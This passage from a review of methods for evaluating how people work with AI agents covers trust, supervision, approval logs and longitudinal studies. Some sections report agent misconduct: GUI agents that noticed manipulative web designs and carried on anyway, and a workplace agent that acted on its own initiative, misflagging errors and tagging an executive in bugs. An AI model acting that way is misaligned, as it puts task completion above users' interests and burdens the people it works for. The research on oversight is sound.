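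The researchers also ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them some 4.9 million times. Ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well. Ads with better text got more clicks and were read for longer, but the agent's advantage in text was small, and the researchers estimated that it raised the click rate by only about 1%. Counting the ads or rating their text alone would have overstated the agent's value in use.

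The messages suggest that keeping to the task helps people work with an agent. Those who did so tended to produce better ads, whereas in human teams social conversation was associated with more ads per person. But the researchers randomised only the partner, not the style of conversation, so the better ads may have come from more capable participants who chatted less with an agent.

### Finished work that is wrong

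The amount of finished work can also be a misleading measure when an agent makes it easy to finish something wrong. This was the concern in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, the think-aloud study in which 20 professionals took a company's data-science test. The test asked them to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record who had left, as the instructions warned, so participants had to invent a stand-in for that information.

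When the agent did the task alone, it made an error called label leakage. It built the stand-in for leaving from facts about each employee, then used the same facts to predict it. For example, if the agent counts anyone with few meetings as a leaver, a model given each person's number of meetings will be almost perfectly accurate, but we learn nothing from it about who actually leaves.

To detect this, the researchers separately scored completeness (how many of the required parts the participant delivered), validity (whether the analysis avoided basic mistakes) and understanding (whether the participant could answer questions about the analysis afterwards). When the person led more of the work, it tended to be less complete (a correlation of −0.59), but the person tended to understand it better (+0.73). Two designers delivered everything the task required but could answer none of the questions.

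Of the 15 people who got as far as building a model, 11 had label leakage, and none of the 11 noticed. The link between heavy delegation and invalid work is weaker than the other two. People who let the agent build the model averaged 52% for validity, compared with 62% for those who steered the building themselves, a gap that could easily be chance in a group this small. The score also left out any part a participant never reached, so people who built less had fewer opportunities to lose marks.

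The time limit sharpened the conflict between finishing and understanding. Participants had 30 minutes, whereas job applicants had several days. With more time, the experts might have finished too.

Neither trust nor people's own account of how they work was a good substitute for these scores. People who trusted AI more were much more confident in their results (correlation 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid. Of the 12 people with less data-science expertise, seven were less involved than they had said they usually were, and none was more involved.

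The researchers chose the task because neither a person nor a model could do it adequately alone in half an hour. They didn't test people without AI, so the study can't measure augmentation or synergy. If they are right about the task, the 2024 meta-analysis could easily miss this kind of work, since it included only experiments that scored people and AI working separately.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

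*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* is a rare study that tests people alone, agents alone, and the two together. The researchers built web pages with 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as hidden costs and pre-ticked boxes. They tested six agents, then compared the best one with people using the pages themselves and with people who watched that agent and could take over at any time.

The researchers defined success separately for each design. For a box ticked in advance, for example, success meant unticking it. People often give up on an annoying website, which also protects them, so the researchers gave agents built on general-purpose models the same way to succeed by telling them they could stop. They also checked whether these agents' written reasoning mentioned the manipulation. This matters because an agent that overlooks a ticked box needs a different remedy from one that notices it and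 carries on.

Agents often didn't recognise the manipulation, and when they did, they tended to put finishing the task first. The designs worked on people for other reasons, such as mental shortcuts and the habit of clicking "accept". People and agents had different weaknesses, so each could in principle have made up for the other's.

Supervision helped the agent avoid more of the traps, but not all of them. Watching the agent also took effort and narrowed people's attention. Synergy would require the supervised agent to do better than both the agent alone and a person using the website without it.

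### Measuring the process as well as the result

A team can fail because the agent lacks skill or because the two partners get in each other's way, and a final score doesn't show which. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test environment that measures both. A person and an agent plan trips, analyse data or write part of a research paper in a shared workspace, and either can act or send a message at any time.

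The researchers measured two aspects of the result. The delivery rate is the share of tasks that the team finished within a set number of steps, and task performance is the quality of the finished ones, from 0 to 1. They also measured two aspects of the process. One was the person's satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 5, which is easier to interpret here than in ratings from deployed agents, because everyone did the same kinds of task. The other was initiative entropy, which shows how evenly the partners share the lead:

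initiative entropy = −(p × log₂ p + q × log₂ q)

Here p and q are the shares of leading messages, such as proposals about what to do next, that came from the person and the agent. The score is 1 if each sent half, 0.47 if the agent sent 90%, and 0 if one side sent them all. A high score isn't necessarily good, because a traveller who has to make half the proposals may have wanted the agent to do more.

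Delivery and quality need to be read together. When a language model played the traveller, an agent running on GPT-4o gave these results:

| | Delivery rate | Quality of delivered plans | Average if undelivered plans score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 87.3% | 0.591 | 0.516 |
| With simulated traveller | 74.5% | 0.641 | 0.478 |

Collaboration produced better plans but fewer of them, and its overall result in the last column was slightly worse. Scoring only the finished plans would have shown only the gain in quality.

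The results with real people looked better. Participants preferred the best collaborative agent's work to that of an agent working alone in 86% of comparisons for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for research writing. These percentages don't show how strongly people preferred one result, and the study didn't test people working without the agent. Communication also failed in 65% of the sessions with real people, and the agent lost track of the situation in 40%. The models date from 2024, so these rates are probably out of date, but the measures would work with any agent.

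### Whether simulated users can replace real ones

Simulated users are cheap and don't get tired, but they may not behave like real ones. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers were too cooperative. They compared 31 simulators with their 451 human participants, scoring each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, its ratings and the agent's success rate with it matched the results for people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulators tended to give the agent all the necessary information at once, and when it made a mistake, they quietly tried something else where a person might have complained. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

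*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model that simulated the customer changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The study also compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the same benchmark's retail tasks. The agent scored lower with simulated users than with people on hard tasks, and higher on moderately difficult ones. These errors can partly cancel out, so testing with a simulator may give about the right average but point to the wrong tasks to improve. The mismatch was largest for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a company that tested only with simulators could miss problems that affect those customers most.

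*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) concludes that high scores on existing criteria, such as similarity to human language, don't establish that a simulator gives useful feedback on an agent. Developers can still use simulators to find where an agent gets stuck, and check the important findings with people. Simulators are much less suitable for measuring synergy, because a language model playing a traveller who books without help is another AI working alone, and its score can't stand in for a person's.

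## Following people and agents over weeks and months

Most of the studies described so far measured each person once. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most research on AI-assisted decisions uses single-session experiments, which can't show whether an effect lasts. People may use an agent at work every day for years, so evaluators also need to measure the same people repeatedly.

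### What one session misses

Suppose the Lisbon traveller uses the same booking agent for a work trip every month. In the first week, the traveller tries every feature out of curiosity. By the fourth month, the novelty has worn off, and the traveller opens the agent only when it saves time. A study in the first week would overestimate how much people use the agent and might underestimate how well they will eventually use it.

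Trust after a failure also takes time to observe, but Oh and colleagues' participants read about the agent's whole week in one sitting. In a field study, Kahr and colleagues tracked logistics professionals' trust as it developed. According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance*, these experts came to trust an AI system over time even though they knew it was imperfect, which suggests that its consistency and transparency mattered as well as its performance.

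People's checking habits can also change over time. Each tester in the Claude Code experiment saw only one dangerous command. Researchers could find out whether individuals become less careful during a session by showing everyone one such command early and another late. Teams also change slowly, for instance in who speaks up and whether colleagues still ask each other for help.

Comparing new users with experienced ones is no substitute for following the same people over time. If people with six months' experience rate their trust at 5.5 out of 7 and newcomers rate theirs at 4.5, trust may have grown, or the people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it in the first month.

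### Four designs and their demands

The simplest design brings the same people back for repeated sessions. Researchers control the tasks, but the studies are often short because participants have to return. *DoubleAgents* (2025) had 10 people use an agent for an hour on each of two consecutive days, and asked about trust and comfort with delegation before, between and after the sessions. Two days can show early learning but are too short for novelty to wear off. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) measured students' trust in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, after one hour and after ten days. Trust rose on average, but students cited Copilot's wrong suggestions as one of the main reasons for trusting it less.

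In a diary study, people record their experiences soon after they happen. This reduces memory errors but asks a lot of participants. *Generative Confidants* (2026) studied people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. It asked for at least three entries in two weeks, each with 12 questions, and sent reminders every two to four days. People may skip an entry on a busy day or after an embarrassing conversation. Tying entries to an event makes them harder to forget. In *Bespoke Visual Assistance* (2026), five blind or low-vision people used coding agents to build tools for themselves and wrote an entry whenever they finished or abandoned a tool, so the diary covered failures too.

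In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension that prompts people to rate a conversation with a chatbot, about travel for example, and prompts them again when it detects a related event such as a booking confirmation. Eight people used it for two weeks. They rated 182 conversations and reconsidered 71 of them, and when their trust changed, it mostly fell (p = 0.045). Participants said they had checked other sources or looked at their options again. Being asked whether they would now rate the conversation differently may have encouraged them to revise their ratings. But the delay is useful, since a traveller can't know how good a hotel recommendation was until after staying there.

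A field deployment puts an agent into people's ordinary work for weeks or months. It requires software that works outside the laboratory, protection for private data and someone to fix faults. It often has no comparison group. A field experiment also randomly assigns who gets the agent, so it needs an organisation that will allow this.

### Five weeks with an AI teammate

Nixon and colleagues studied teams over five weekly sessions in an undergraduate education course in the United States. They randomly divided 50 students into 17 teams, and 48 consented to the use of their data. In each session, a team spent about ten minutes solving a problem in a text chat with an agent called Alex Ivy, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent chose when to speak, and the software limited it to roughly 30% of the turns.

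Nine teams were randomly assigned an agent that challenged ideas. If a team agreed too quickly, this agent asked what-if questions or brought up people whose interests the team had overlooked. The other eight teams had a supportive agent, which invited quiet members to contribute and acknowledged ideas that others had ignored. It was instructed not to propose solutions or judge ideas. After each session, students completed a survey and recorded spoken reflections.

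| What the researchers measured | How the supportive agent's teams compared with the others | p |
|---|---|---|
| Social words in replies to the agent | More from the first session, with no further increase | 0.095 |
| Rated helpfulness of the agent | Lower in every session | < 0.001 |
| Perceived collaboration within the team | Lower at first, higher at the end | 0.015 |
| Positive-emotion words in spoken reflections | Lower at first, higher at the end | 0.017 |

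Students seem to have adapted their language to the agent immediately, but this is the least certain of the four results. The estimated difference was large (Hedges' g = 0.81), but its interval ran from −0.18 to 1.81, so there may be no difference.

Students rated the agent as more helpful in the weekly sessions where it wrote more. Their trust in AI before the study predicted neither their ratings nor how the ratings changed. Nixon and colleagues describe this pattern as continuous calibration. However, an agent can write more without being more dependable, so students may have just rewarded it for saying more. They may also have given the supportive agent low ratings because its instructions prevented it from helping with the solution.

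The collaboration result is the best argument for measuring more than once. Anyone choosing between the two agents after one session, or by helpfulness in any session, would have picked the challenging one, but its teams ended up reporting worse collaboration.

### How well the crossover holds up

The study had only 17 teams, so the size of the crossover is very uncertain (g = 1.30, interval 0.25 to 2.35), and a few unusual teams could have influenced it. The researchers excluded the third session because of a technical fault, so the result is based on four sessions, or about 40 minutes of conversation per team. Excluding the session was reasonable because the fault was unrelated to the agents' roles, but it left a gap in the middle of the period when the change took place.

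The researchers also revised the agent after the first session. They relaxed both roles' constraints a little and used new software to decide when the agent should speak. They argue that this can't explain the crossover, because both roles changed in the same way at the same time. But the same revision could have helped one role more than the other. If the original agent was especially clumsy at being supportive, that alone could explain why teams with the supportive agent started lower. Repeating the test with only the second, fourth and fifth sessions would address this, but the researchers report no such test.

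Perceived collaboration was the average of students' answers to three survey questions about whether team members combined different ideas, built on each other's ideas and addressed disagreements. Cronbach's alpha was 0.64, which implies an average correlation of only about 0.37 between the questions. Such noise is more likely to hide a real difference than to create one. A bigger limitation is that these answers are students' impressions, and the researchers didn't score the teams' solutions. The same crossover in the spoken reflections is reassuring, but counting positive words doesn't show what students felt positive about. Agreement between students in the chat moved in the same direction, but that result failed the researchers' checks.

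Even if the crossover is real, the agent's support may not have caused it. Some students called the supportive agent an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man", and teams that found their agent less helpful tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.64). Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that teams may have bonded over coping with the agent. The supportive agent's teams also gave the lowest ratings, so 17 teams are too few to separate the effect of its support from the effect of coping with an unhelpful agent. The study also had no teams without an agent, so it can't show how much collaboration improves anyway as students get to know each other. The researchers tested the pattern on the same data that had suggested it, so they call their tests robustness checks and leave confirmation to a future study with a plan registered in advance.

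### Why 48 students are not 48 cases

Students in the same team rate the same conversation. If the agent interrupts a team at a bad moment, all three members may mark it down, and an analysis that treats them as unrelated would count one bad moment three times. A standard formula corrects for this:

effective number of students = number of students / (1 + (average team size − 1) × ICC)

The ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between teams. The average team here had 48/17, or 2.8, students. If teammates were no more alike in their ratings than strangers, the ICC would be 0 and the 48 students would count as 48. If teammates always gave identical ratings, it would be 1 and they would count as 17. With an ICC of 0.3, which is only an example,

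effective number of students = 48 / (1 + 1.8 × 0.3) = 31

An analysis that treated the 48 students as independent cases would then make the margin of error about a fifth too small. Counting each student's four sessions separately, for 192 cases, would also be wrong, because a student who dislikes talkative agents will probably rate the agent low every week.

Nixon and colleagues dealt with this by randomly reassigning the labels "challenging" and "supportive" among the 17 teams 10,000 times and counting how often the shuffled labels produced a crossover as strong as the real one. A p-value of 0.015 means that this happened in about 150 of the shuffles. Each shuffle keeps a team's students and sessions together, so the test never treats one team's good month as several independent results.

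The same caution applies to the browser study, where eight people supplied all 71 follow-up ratings. Researchers can't correct for this unless they know who gave each answer. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analysed Reddit posts about the agent OpenClaw without stable identifiers for their authors, so its percentages describe posts rather than people, and one enthusiast could have written many of the posts.

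### Agents among working adults

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied Team Agent, an AI agent that joined the group chats, documents and bug lists of more than 20 teams at a large technology company over five months. It could answer requests and also acted on its own initiative, for example by filing bugs or scheduling meetings. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams. The paper's co-authors included the agent's developers, who saw only the final findings and anonymised quotations.

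Opinions of the agent ranged from "lifesaver" to something people had to manage or ignore. It once flagged differences between document versions as errors, and developers lost part of a morning to its comments. It also tagged one team's vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. One person learned early on "not to trust it" and began to ignore it, which left the agent little chance to regain that person's trust. Another said, "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space". Some teams instead treated it like a new employee and gave it small tasks where mistakes did little harm. Qadri and colleagues recommend giving agents little autonomy at first and more as they prove dependable.

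Several people described changes in how their teams communicated. Some moved sensitive conversations, such as ones about hiring, to private chats without the agent. One suspected the team was using its group chat less. Another noticed that when the agent reacted to a request for help, colleagues assumed someone was dealing with the request and said nothing.

These reports can't show how trust or communication changed over time, because the researchers interviewed each person once. Eight of the 17 had used the agent for a month or less. Qadri and colleagues call their data a snapshot and recommend diaries and logs for future work. Counting messages between colleagues before and after teams received the agent would be a simple test of whether the group chats became less active. The test would be more convincing if teams received the agent on different, randomly chosen dates.

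*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 158 professional software engineers in October 2024 and 101 in April 2025, of whom 95 answered both times. The engineers rated whether AI made them spend more or less time on six kinds of work. None of the six ratings changed reliably on its own, but when grouped, they shifted towards more time reviewing, testing and debugging code relative to designing, writing and restructuring it (p = 0.006).

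The engineers' worries also changed, with the share whose main concern was maintainability (how easy the code will be to change later) rising from 3% to 19%. People may notice maintainability problems only after months of working with AI-written code, although the survey can't confirm this.

Asking the same people twice also made changes easier to see. The average rating for time spent reviewing code rose by 0.12 points across all respondents, but by 0.23 among engineers who answered both surveys. Neither increase was statistically reliable. Repeating a question can also miss a change if the first answers are already near the end of the scale. In the first survey, 81% already said they spent less time writing code, so many had little room to report a further drop.

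### From the interview to the job

The largest study here, *Voice AI in Firms*, followed job applicants. Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment company to test an agent that interviews people by voice. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), the 48 job postings were all for entry-level customer service work in the Philippines. The experiment changed who collected the information, but human recruiters assessed every interview and decided whom to hire.

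*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes an experiment that randomised 67,056 job applications. The researchers assigned 53,660 of these to either an AI agent or a human interviewer, and let the other applicants choose. Applicants interviewed by the agent were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 18% more likely to stay at least a month. Professional recruiters had predicted otherwise, according to the abstract of an earlier version of the study, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). That abstract put the increase in retention at 17%.

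Following people into the job makes the increase in offers easier to interpret. More offers might only mean that recruiters had become less selective, in which case the extra employees might soon have left. But the retention figure doesn't mean that people hired through the agent stayed longer. It is a share of all applicants, including those who never got an offer. Suppose each group had 1,000 applicants:

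| | Started the job | Still there after a month | Share of starters who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human interviewer | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Agent | 118 | 94 | 80% |

At the company, the number of employees who started and the number who stayed both rose by 18%, so starters were about as likely to stay as before.

Using all applicants as the base also keeps the two groups comparable, because applicants were randomly assigned. The people who accepted jobs were no longer a random selection. If the agent led recruiters to hire different kinds of people, comparing only employees would mix the effect of the interview with differences between those people.

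The agent also had drawbacks. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of its interviews and that recruiters took about twice as long to review them. Staying in a job for a month is weak evidence of how well someone does it, and the company had productivity records for only some of the people it hired. The results cover one company and one type of work, and they measure hiring outcomes, not whether recruiters' trust in the agent was calibrated.

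### When the agent changes during the study

An agent may get a new model or new features during a study, which may change how users behave regardless of their experience with it. In *Working Through Representation* (2026), seven people used a shared visual workspace with agents for three months. After two weeks, one of them complained about having to re-upload papers that were already in a reference library. In the fourth week, the researchers let participants connect their own agents, and that person's agent could then fetch the papers itself. Between the seventh and ninth weeks, the agents gained more power to edit the workspace. If participants had rated their satisfaction every week, an increase after the fourth week could have come from practice or from the new connection.

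Vella and Blincoe couldn't hold the software constant either, since 82% of the engineers who answered both surveys had changed their combination of tools in between. The shift towards checking code may have come from the engineers' growing experience, newer tools or both.

Researchers can ask the provider to keep one version available, but in a long study they may end up evaluating an agent that nobody uses any more. Otherwise, they should record the version alongside every answer and run the same test tasks each week to detect changes that the provider didn't announce. They can also recruit a second group after an update. Suppose average trust is 4.0 in week 1, the agent gets a new model in week 5, and the same people's trust is 5.0 in week 8. New users who first meet the updated agent in week 8 report 4.7. Then

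effect of the update = 4.7 − 4.0 = 0.7

effect of experience = 5.0 − 4.7 = 0.3

This assumes that the two groups are alike and that the update affects newcomers and experienced users equally. The second assumption may be wrong if the update disrupts familiar routines. Giving the update to a random half of the participants first would be a stronger test.

### When people leave

Dropout can make a declining product look stable. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) studied professional developers over five days as they used a programming assistant that offered suggestions without being asked. Developers chose to view 52% of the suggestions that followed a commit, which is when a developer saves a finished piece of work. The paper treats the steadiness of this rate over the five days as evidence that repeated exposure didn't make the suggestions less useful, but the number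 of computers in active use fell from 18 to 8 in that time.

Suppose 8 of 18 developers start by viewing 75% of the suggestions and the other 10 view 34%. If everyone gets the same number of suggestions, the overall rate is 52%. If the 10 less interested developers then leave and the remaining 8 drop to 52%, the overall rate is still 52%, although everyone has lost interest or left. The developers who stopped in the actual study may have had other reasons, such as a busy week. The usage logs were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether the people who left had given lower ratings in the surveys.

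Vella and Blincoe compared the engineers who answered both surveys with those who dropped out, and found no significant differences in gender, experience, role, programming language, company size or country. They did not compare the two groups' attitudes to AI, which would have been more relevant, although the first survey had asked for people's initial impressions of the tools.

Researchers can also calculate how much dropout could change a result. If 100 people start a study, 60 finish, and 45 of those 60 trust the agent more than they did at the start, trust appears to have risen for 75% of people. The true figure could be anywhere from 45%, if none of the 40 who left had come to trust the agent more, to 85%, if all of them had. Asking people one question about their trust as they leave would narrow that range considerably.

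## Reading trust from records of everyday use

A company that runs an agent can log every approval, refusal and interruption by every user. These records cover far more people than an experiment could, and nobody has to keep a diary or answer a survey. But they show only what people did, which is a measure of reliance, and researchers have to infer trust from that.

### What else could explain each action

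Four kinds of action may indicate trust, and each has other possible causes:

| Action in the record | What it may indicate | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Turning on auto-approval | Willingness to let the agent act unchecked | Tiredness with prompts, a test environment where mistakes do no harm, or the product's default setting |
| Interrupting the agent | Doubt about what it is doing | A slow agent, a change of mind, or a longer task with more chances to interrupt |
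| Rejecting a plan | Doubt about its judgement | A wish to change one detail, or vague instructions |
| Leaving it to work for a long time | Confidence that it will manage alone | A bigger task, a slower model, or lunch |

People often turn on auto-approval to get rid of prompts, so using it doesn't necessarily show trust. In a small user study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of the 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who accept the risk of full auto-approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Willingness to grant permission also depends on where the agent runs. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.0% of respondents were more willing to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its maker, while 82.2% were more willing if the agent was running in a controlled or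 isolated environment. Someone who lets an agent do anything on a spare computer with no valuable files may not trust it.

### Auto-approval and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on millions of interactions with the company's agents and models. For Claude Code, it compared interruptions per turn among people who had used the product for different numbers of sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

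New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

Experienced users auto-approve more often than beginners but also interrupt more often, so they seem to have both more trust and more distrust if those behaviors are read as signs of each. Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic takes the interruptions as evidence that these users are still watching. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that more than 90% of the time,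 even experienced users don't step in.

The reasons for interrupting also varied. Anthropic had its Claude model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users had enough help to continue alone, which does not suggest distrust.

Unattended work is just as hard to interpret. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. This growth didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic suspects that trust contributed, along with more ambitious tasks and a better product. Turns this long are far too rare to describe the typical user. They also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users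 doubled.

### Supervision, harder tasks or different people

The change in supervision is plausible, but it would have to be dramatic to explain the interruptions by itself. Let a be the interruption rate with auto-approval on, and m the rate with it off. If these rates were the same for everyone and both kinds of session had equally many turns, then

new users: 0.2 × a + 0.8 × m = 5%

experienced users: 0.4 × a + 0.6 × m = 9%

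The solution is a = 21% and m = 1%, which means people would have to interrupt 21 times as often with auto-approval on as with it off. Some difference is likely, since people who see prompts can refuse an action without interrupting, but a gap that large suggests that something else contributed. Publishing separate interruption rates for the two settings would test this directly.

Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote. Its follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covered about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the estimated value of the average task rose by 27%. The agent also did more per instruction for people who seemed to know the subject well, with about 12 actions for experts and five for novices. Longer turns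 give people more chances to interrupt. If the chance of an interruption were always 1% per action, the rates per turn would be

five actions: 1 − 0.99⁵ = 5%

twelve actions: 1 − 0.99¹² = 11%

Interruptions per turn would more than double even though people were no more watchful, so researchers should also report interruptions per action or per minute. This doesn't prove that longer turns caused the increase, because expertise in a subject isn't the same as experience with Claude Code.

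Third, the experienced users may have differed from other users from the start. The study compared users by experience only among people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Suppose 200 of 1,000 new users always use auto-approval and 800 never do. If 100 of the auto-approvers and 150 of the others reach 750 sessions, the share using auto-approval rises from 20% among new users to 40% among experienced ones, although nobody has changed their behaviour.

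Individual differences may well be large enough to matter when reading trust from records of use. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, compared with 2.1% for differences between kinds of work.

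All three explanations could be partly right. A better analysis would follow the same people from their first session onwards and compare similar tasks.

### Following the same reviewers

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed the same 400 people over time, using public records from GitHub, a site where developers share code and review proposed changes to it. Each person had reviewed at least 10 changes written by agents, and together they made 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The researchers split each person's reviews into an early and a late half.

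Approvals of the agents' code rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early halves to 36.8% in the late ones. The same people supplied both halves, so newcomers and dropouts can't explain the increase. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Reviewers' comments on the agents' code also fell, from an average of 1.01 per review among the earliest reviews to 0.79 among the latest.

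Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals: reviewers may have learned that the agents were dependable, had too much work, or got into the habit of approving. The researchers favour habit because the people whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. All the agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no measure of the code's quality. The median time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but the researchers couldn't tell from the record how much of that time anyone spent reading.

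Following the same people rules out a changing mix of users as an explanation, but it doesn't show whether their trust became better calibrated. To judge calibration, researchers would need to know which of the approved changes turned out to be faulty.

### Approving commands but rejecting plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. The company suggests that many people approve commands by reflex and think harder about plans.

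The two rates alone don't show that people approve commands carelessly. Most commands are routine, so someone who read every prompt carefully might still approve 97% of them. A plan contains many decisions, and disagreeing with one may be enough to reject it. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't started carrying it out. The experiment with 1,053 paid testers is much better evidence of careless approval, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

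Independent records suggest that people often step in at the planning stage. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Finishing a plan and asking to start work made up only 0.1% of the agents' actions, but it was the last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted.

Careful people may also check some things and not others. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without looking closely. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help, since 70% of developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who hadn't.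 The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear of and how many prompts they see.

An approval rate also depends on which permission prompts the product displays. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing, which confines an agent to a restricted part of the computer, cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Suppose users see 1,000 prompts and refuse 30, an approval rate of 97%. If a sandbox removes 840 harmless prompts that users had approved, the rate falls to 81% (130 of 160), and users look stricter even though they made the same decisions on the remaining prompts.

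### When auto-approval becomes the default

People once had to turn on auto-approval themselves, so using it was at least a choice. Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, so the share of sessions in auto mode no longer shows how many people would have chosen it. A person may now be in it because they trust the agent, trust the AI check that screens its actions, or have never opened the settings.

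The February figures had the opposite problem. Users then had to approve each action manually by default, so beginners who wanted auto-approval may not have found it yet. Anthropic notes that some of the increase in auto-approval with experience may come from people adjusting the product to their preferences.

Auto mode also differs from the older settings that let every action through, because its users rely on the AI check as well as on the agent. The remaining prompts are different too. Anthropic returns users to manual approval after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so those prompts come from sessions that have already run into trouble. A fall in the approval rate after August might therefore not mean that people had become more careful.

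Even before the change, manual and automatic approval were not clearly separate. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed permission prompts. Another 43% of command-line users had written rules so broad that, in Anthropic's view, they almost amounted to allowing any command. A study that counted everyone outside full auto-approval as a careful checker would have greatly overestimated the number of careful checkers.

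Researchers can still learn from a setting if the record shows whether the user chose it or inherited it. Switching away from the default is a decision, although an employer may have made it for the whole company. Claude Code's business customers kept manual approval as their default for longer, so researchers can compare them with customers whose default changed earlier. The two groups differ in other ways, so randomly assigning the default to new users would be a stronger test. It would show how the default affects interruptions and mistakes, but researchers would still need to ask people about their trust to measure it.

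### Adding ratings to the record

OpenHands, an open-source programming agent, invites users to rate its performance from one to five stars each time it finishes a piece of work. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) used these ratings to compare versions of the agent across more than 36,000 sessions with over 15,000 people. The software randomly assigned a version to each new conversation.

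Only about 5% of sessions received a rating. The researchers' method, PULSE, therefore trains a model to predict the rating of the other sessions. The model uses 15 features of each session, such as the tone of the user's messages, how many they sent, whether the agent seemed to misunderstand them, and whether the finished code went into the shared project. In words, the basic estimate is

estimated satisfaction = average prediction for unrated sessions + average error of prediction for rated sessions

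where the error is the real rating minus the predicted one. In symbols,

μ̂ = (1/N) × Σ f(X̃ⱼ) + (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

Here n is the number of rated sessions and N is the number of unrated ones. Yᵢ is a real rating, f(Xᵢ) is the prediction for the same session, and f(X̃ⱼ) is the prediction for an unrated session. The second term corrects the model's predictions if they are generally too high or too low.

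Suppose a company tries two versions of a booking agent, and each has 100 rated trips and 2,000 unrated ones:

| | Average rating | Average prediction, rated trips | Average prediction, unrated trips | Estimated satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 + (4.2 − 4.0) = 3.9 |
| New version | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 + (4.3 − 4.2) = 4.2 |

The new version leads by 0.1 stars in the ratings alone, but by 0.3 in the estimate. The old version's rated trips appear to have gone unusually well, which made it look better than it was.

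PULSE also sets how much the predictions count, using a weight λ:

μ̂(λ) = average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

This is the same as the basic estimate when λ = 1 and the plain average of the ratings when λ = 0. PULSE calculates λ from the data and makes it smaller when the predictions are less informative. In the example, λ = 0.5 would give 4.05 and 4.25, a gap of 0.2 stars.

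The method assumes that rated and unrated sessions differ only by chance. In OpenHands, they were similar on most of the 15 features, but people who left ratings sent more messages. If quiet users are less satisfied than talkative users even when the model's inputs are the same, the correction will be too favourable. Comparing versions is safer because a bias that affects both equally cancels out.

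### What PULSE found about agent designs

The table gives the change in satisfaction for each comparison, with 95% intervals:

| Change to the agent | Ratings alone | PULSE |
|---|---|---|
| From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) |
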